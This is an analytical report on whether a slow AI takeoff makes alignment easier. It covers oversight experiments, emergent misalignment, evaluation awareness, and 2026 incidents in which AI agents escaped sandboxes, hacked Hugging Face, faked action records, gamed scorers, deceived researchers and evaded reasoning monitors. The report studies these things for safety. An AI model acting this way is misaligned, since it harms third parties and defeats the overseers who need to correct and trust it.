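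*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest. It responds to views like that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival depends on the race. The paper argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the expected benefits of racing at much lower risk. This is a good reason to seek an agreement before racing. It is less useful to a side whose rival is already racing and won't negotiate, because in a stag hunt that side does better by racing too. Deterrence could change this by reducing what the rival gains from racing.

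### Agreements between countries

Even if two countries both prefer to hold back, each has to know in time if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

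Safety rules that only the leader adopts can raise the world's probability of catastrophe, even if they lower the leader's own. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk and a requirement to do research with older models both have this effect. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have a very capable AI of its own. Rules that spread the delay over the whole takeoff have less of this problem.

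Computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed would need to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The less time there is to respond, the more the countries must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement is no longer worth keeping once monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example.

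Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost makes the agreement never worth making. If both countries also carry out extra safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. These figures depend on how much Gan assumes each country values its position, but the agreement has a time limit whenever computing power grows while the frontier stands still. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would make the agreement last longer.

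The agreement also becomes harder to keep as followers gain computing power. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If a slow takeoff lets other countries build up their computing power before anyone proposes a pause, the pause will be harder to police.

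## Experiments on AI models: whether earlier systems reveal and help correct the faults of later ones

Gan's models include the assumption that each month of safety research makes the next AI system safer. Nobody has tested this directly, because no experiment can run the same takeoff at two different speeds. Researchers have instead tested some of the mechanisms that would have to work for a slower takeoff to help. They have used weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, looked for dangerous faults in current models, checked whether fixes last, and used AI for safety research.

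### Supervising a stronger model

If developers move in small steps, each AI system could supervise the training of a slightly stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this at OpenAI, with small models standing in for the human supervisors of superhuman AI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A student that merely copied its teacher would do no better than the teacher. But the student might already know a lot about the task from its earlier training, and flawed labels might be enough to bring this out. They measured success as

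$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right, and the student would get 90 percent right after training on correct answers. If the student instead gets 75 percent right after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

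The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20 percent even with very weak teachers, and often more than half for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size | Large improvement, especially for the largest students |
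| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10 percent, and almost never above 20 | No improvement |

The last column comes closest to testing small steps. Burns and colleagues placed two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student, so that each model taught a somewhat larger one. This helped in chess, where students had learned little from much weaker teachers. It helped little or not at all on the other two tasks, although those tests were preliminary. The failure at predicting people's preferences matters most for alignment, because developers use such predictions to decide what to reward a chatbot for.

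On the language questions, a better training method improved results far more than using intermediate models did. When the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, the largest student trained by the weakest teacher recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap instead of about 25 percent. So a slow takeoff could help by giving researchers time to find methods like this, whether or not it also made the steps between models smaller.

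Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human mistakes easier to copy, because they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students may also have seen similar questions during earlier training, whereas nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. It recommends stopping training before the student begins to fit the teacher's errors.

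None of these students was trying to mislead its teacher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case with four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. In Mafia, one of six players secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out which player it is. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another reviews it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third decides what happens.

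They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The table gives their estimates for an overseer that is 400 points behind in general ability and uses the best number of intermediate models.

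| Game | Whose skill grows faster with general ability | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The overseer's | 13.5 percent |
| Debate | The overseer's | 51.7 percent |
| Backdoor Code | The opponent's | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | The overseer's | 9.4 percent |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap widens further. The models that played the games spanned only 274 points of general ability, so these estimates also assume that the trends continue well beyond that range.

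In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but within the range of models tested, their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. This result is more reassuring than the paper's success rate.

### One large step or several small ones

Engels and colleagues also worked out when an overseer should cross a large gap in stages. At each stage, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed. If skill at overseeing and skill at evading rise equally with general ability, their formula for the chance of overall success can take the form

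$$\left(1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Here $g$ is the total gap in general ability, $n$ is the number of steps, and $a$ is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Both $g$ and $a$ are in Elo points. The table shows the formula's results for a gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equal 99 percent of the time | Overseer beats an equal 91 percent of the time | Overseer beats an equal half the time |
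|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 9 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 83 percent | 25 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 4 | 88 percent | 33 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 20 | 78 percent | 9 percent | Almost zero |

Small steps help a great deal when overseeing is much easier than evading oversight. When the two are equally hard, small steps make failure even more likely, because the overseer has to win a series of games and has at most an even chance of winning each one.

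Even in the best case, 20 steps are worse than four. An overseer that beats an equal 99 percent of the time can still lose, so even the smallest step carries some risk. These risks add up, and at 100 steps the chance of success in the first column would be only 35 percent. Dividing progress into smaller steps cannot make up for a weak method of oversight, but a longer takeoff could give researchers time to improve the method, which would raise $a$.

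The formula treats the steps as independent, but an overseer might miss the same mistakes as the one it learned from. The formula also assumes that once an overseer has beaten a system, that system can be trusted to oversee the next one. In the games, beating an opponent only meant catching or containing it, so developers would still have to correct whatever made it misbehave.

### Faults that appear in present models

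Researchers found emergent misalignment while AI was still far too weak to take over. In this fault, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley's group trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. Most of the effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

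About 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group picked because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give both figures in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and then test how common the fault is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, trained copies of the same models on secure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

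GPT-4o showed the fault again, but only two of the open-weight models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run. This is a problem for the argument that weaker systems reveal the faults of stronger ones, because a developer that ran the experiment on its smaller models could have found nothing wrong, then encountered the fault in its largest.

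But a different test might have found the fault sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier research in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code produced no emergent misalignment, while training on bad medical advice produced it about 42 percent of the time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate for medical advice was at most 9 percent. So smaller models can give some warning if researchers happen to try the right kind of training data.

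The evidence on size is still thin, because it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between twelve models from four families. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that another study of open-weight models found rates well under 1 percent and no reliable trend with size, though that study included no model above 32 billion parameters.

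In these experiments, the researchers chose the bad examples themselves. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, a form of specification gaming like that of OpenAI's boat-racing agent. This is more worrying because models can learn to reward hack in ordinary training without anyone showing them how. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the finding with separate experiments, in which misalignment rose clearly at about the point where models learned to reward hack and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to.

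Most of this evidence is what models write in response to test questions. A model that writes that it wants to rule the world may not have a lasting goal it would act on, so these experiments are better evidence that bad behaviour can spread than that present models seek power. They still support the hope that some routes to misalignment will become visible before the models are dangerous.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

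Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn to write insecure code well before they become broadly misaligned, so a developer can often prevent emergent misalignment by stopping training in between. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75 and 87 percent.

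Stopping training early appeared to prevent the fault in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only conceal it in Qwen3-235B. When the researchers used prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like the version trained on secure code, while the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned one. The researchers could not distinguish these cases with the ordinary tests.

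Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with three other fixes. One is to mix the bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

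The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when insecure code made up 20 or 90 percent of the mixture. The cue was a formatting instruction that made the question look more like the coding examples.

| Model | Without the cue, at any mixture up to 90 percent | With the cue, 20 percent insecure code | With the cue, 90 percent insecure code |
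|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent | 25.0 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 percent | 31.2 percent | 43.3 percent |

The result was similar when models were trained afterwards on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembled the insecure code. A developer would naturally train in this order, with the good examples second, if it discovered the fault and then tried to train it away.

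In the third fix, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it does not learn to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, it kept misalignment close to the level found in models that had never learned to reward hack. But Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the ones used in training could bring the misalignment back, even instructions with the opposite meaning. Training models on answers they had written themselves, which is closer to how companies train frontier models, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

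*Shallow Beliefs* also describes an attempt to get the same benefit by changing what a model believes. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief when asked directly. When questioners argued against the belief, the model still expressed it more often than a model that had not been trained on the documents. But this training did not prevent the misalignment that comes from reward hacking. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change its behaviour.

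The fixes still often remove misbehaviour from ordinary situations and reduce it elsewhere. The researchers found the hidden misalignment, but they knew what the bad training data looked like and could write questions to match. A developer that hasn't noticed a few bad examples in its training data would not know what to look for. Extra time helps such a developer only if its researchers use it to search for faults outside the situations they already test.

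### Tests that a model can recognise

A developer's tests are also less informative if the model can distinguish them from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It weakens the main assumption behind testing, that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. All six distinguished tests from ordinary use somewhere in their internal computation. This doesn't mean they all behaved differently in tests or mentioned the difference in their answers.

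The argument about slow takeoff depends on how quickly models get better at telling tests from real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured this ability in open models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Models with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher on average. If that trend continued, a model would need roughly 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B to match people. Training models to follow instructions mattered more, adding between 0.05 and 0.17, while letting them reason before answering made no reliable difference.

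This suggests that tests lose value gradually rather than suddenly. However, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no steady relationship between model size and evaluation awareness across 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the internal signal sometimes became weaker as models grew. These results make it hard to predict from earlier models how well a future one will recognise tests.

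The way models recognise tests may change too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) compared six models with at most 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones mostly reacted to the format of a prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about its content. Disguising the format of tests could therefore work on one generation of models but fail on the next, which might recognise the tests for a different reason. Small steps between models would make this change easier to notice, as long as developers checked for it in each new model.

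All of these studies used open-weight models much smaller than the largest ones in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The studies are better evidence about how evaluation awareness develops than about how far it has developed in frontier models.

### Using AI for safety research

Carlsmith's hope for a slow takeoff depends largely on AI being able to speed up safety research before it can take over. The best evidence so far that current models can do some of this work comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

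For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After an automated reviewer approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions as training data. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

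The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is direct evidence that at least some fixes developed on a weaker model work on a stronger one. When the agents had only one test to improve on, rather than several different ones, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

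Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas than people can, at about 4 dollars an hour compared with 150 dollars for the human participants.

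The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and excluded those attempts. In most of them, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, although a few agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not apply to agents that do.

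In the experiment most relevant to small steps in ability, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The two scored 156 and 158 on an Epoch AI index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covers only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce.

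The study doesn't settle whether the agents removed the faults or hid them. Unseen tests and open-ended conversations with an automated auditor make simple cheating less likely, and in the experiment with Sonnet 5 the researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested. But they did not check whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a frontier model would normally receive.

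The agents also had an unusually clear target, because each fault had tests that could score a method automatically. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such tests, and that people often can't judge whether the work is right. Even an AI that isn't sabotaging the research may then produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with an error that neither people nor other AI agents notice. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which assesses AI agents on long research and development tasks, concludes that they work more like engineers improving a system than like independent researchers.

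The length of a takeoff would matter more for faults that take longer to test. The agents could compare about 150 methods in at most two days because each attempt took half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when a model works on a task for several days, and they worry that alignment research will therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. More computing power would allow more attempts at once, but would help less when each attempt depended on the result of the last. A takeoff of a few months might leave time for only one such search, while one of several years would allow many.

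### The step to a system that could take over

A developer that moves in small steps has to keep control each time. Engels and colleagues consider what happens if new systems arrive at regular intervals of $\tau$ and each brings the same probability $p$ of permanently losing control. The chance of still being in control falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau$$

With a 10 percent risk per system, this is about 6.6 intervals. That is less than seven months if a new system arrives every month, but more than six years if one arrives every year. But if it takes ten systems to get through the takeoff, the total risk is 65 percent on either schedule. As with Gan's step hazard, extra time between systems helps only if safety research reduces $p$.

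Smaller steps reduced failure in chess, and they should reduce it in supervision when overseeing a model is much easier than evading oversight. The experiments give less reason to expect smaller steps to help when a teacher's judgments are poor even for a model of similar size, or when the tests miss a fault that the next system will inherit.

It is also hard to estimate $p$ for a system that could take over. In Wargames, the researchers told a model to play an AI trying to escape, and another model decided whether it had succeeded. Engels and colleagues point out that a model able to describe a clever escape might not be able to carry it out. The experiments could also understate the danger, because none of the models had a realistic chance of taking over. This is Yudkowsky's problem of the first critical try.

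## The record so far: how gradual progress has been and how developers answered warnings

During 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The models in Wargames had only described doing this. These incidents gave developers real warnings to act on. Their implications for a slow takeoff depend partly on whether AI had been improving gradually beforehand.

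### How gradual progress has been

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Progress on this measure has been fairly smooth apart from that one acceleration.

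METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but it has doubled every three to four months since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure, and METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon has reached about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

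The models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of real work. He cites OpenAI's data on the tasks that AI completes inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's chart would predict.

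Scores on single benchmarks have jumped much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30 percent in July and 63 percent in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the September model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 percent with different supporting software, so part of a jump can come from the test setup.

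Steady improvement can also produce a jump like this, because a score barely moves until models are almost good enough to answer the questions. On the three scores above, the odds of success rose about 85-fold in the four months to 24 July and about fourfold in the six weeks from then to 3 September. In both periods, the odds roughly tripled each month. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but steady improvement could explain them. The jump still matters when the test measures something dangerous. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, described in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6 Astra exploited recent flaws in the Chrome browser in 31.5 percent of attempts. Its successor, released about eleven weeks later, succeeded in 53.5 percent.

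### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Takeoff could speed up abruptly if AI began doing much of the research. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just short of a doubling and it considered a larger speed-up plausible.

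METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and their report largely supersedes that statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

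The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from every developer, it gets 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

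METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about that number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both estimates are right, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

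Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster.

None of this makes progress discontinuous by Shah and colleagues' definition, because AI that does research adds to the effort going into progress. But such AI could still compress progress into a short time, and Anthropic may have seen the beginning of that. Nobody can yet measure how long the takeoff will last, because it is not clear that it has started. OpenAI's president suggested in September that people may later date AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra, while the ARC Prize Foundation said mastering its benchmark was not proof of AGI.

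People outside the companies also see progress in larger steps than people inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. With the internal models included, the scores show an acceleration. If faults first appear in unreleased models, only the developer can notice them.

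### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack in July 2026 began with a model of this kind. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent.

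The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store from which they could download software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in the store during training, and used it to reach the internet | One team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who later handled the outage did not know how much the messages mattered |
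| 26 June to 5 July | Gained administrator access to the store and overloaded it | Treated the outage as a security incident, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Did not detect the attack |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on 19 July, began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

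OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. One of them was Cotra, whose account of the training game had anticipated some of their findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

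The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

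Some agents also learned to fake the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of them were small tests. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and can't rule out that it misled them.

### Whether the agents were seeking power

The agents gained passwords, administrator rights and control of other companies' computers, which OpenAI had not intended. This counts as power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, like the hacking by the electrical-grid AI in his hypothetical example. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather things that might help the group, and a few ruined their own chances of success by running experiments for the others.

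But an agent that exceeds its permitted scope does not necessarily have a lasting goal of gaining power. These agents sought access because it might help them pass a test, and they might have had no use for it afterwards. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

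These observations don't rule out a lasting goal either, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can stay hidden in ordinary use. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had limited the outside review mainly to the week of the attack.

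OpenAI's own look at training provides more useful evidence on the claim about goals. OpenAI found that the agents increasingly probed their test environments and sent one another unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training rewarded some of this cheating. The fault therefore grew gradually and left traces that people could have found, as supporters of a slower takeoff would hope.

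### How OpenAI answered the warning

Three separate questions matter here: whether OpenAI noticed the fault, whether it slowed its work, and whether it fixed the cause.

OpenAI noticed the first signs about six weeks before the attack, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. It rebuilt the store, which removed the message board but didn't correct the agents' tendency to make one. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. More time would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also passed on warnings and used the monitors it had.

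OpenAI slowed its work only briefly. It paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned such run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it linked its agents to the attack.

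It is harder to say whether OpenAI fixed the cause. It isolated the sandboxes better and required monitors on all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. These measures make an escape more difficult or easier to detect, but they don't change what a model tries to do. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents, and this training could change what they try to do.

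OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test based on the incident, in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known fault, but OpenAI designed the test after the attack, and a model may behave differently when faced with a different temptation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, better evidence would require independent researchers to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes reliably address it. METR says this could take weeks or months.

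In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it may be the last. That would fit Cotra's argument that developers who penalise the attempts they catch could teach models to make only attempts that won't be caught.

### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

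The first breaches therefore went unreported for about three months, and Anthropic disclosed them only after OpenAI had made its own disclosure. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Correcting the misconfiguration would remove the opportunity the models had used, but it would not explain why they carried on once inside real systems, if they could tell the systems were real.

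### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI noticed quickly this time and paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

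OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws they found, and says none of these flaws would have let the agents escape easily without its monitors detecting them.

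On 22 October, METR and Redwood described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Even if every flaw had been patched, that would not explain why a second model had looked for a way out.

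### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer acting on a fault before a model reached the public. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company cancelled the release because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal and adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

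The decision delayed one product more than it slowed the company. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and was the first released OpenAI model to reach the company's High threshold for helping to improve AI.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the company had not fully fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the report as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Those monitors were a large part of OpenAI's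 response to the Hugging Face attack, so a fix that works on one model may already be weaker on the next.

### What commits developers to slow down

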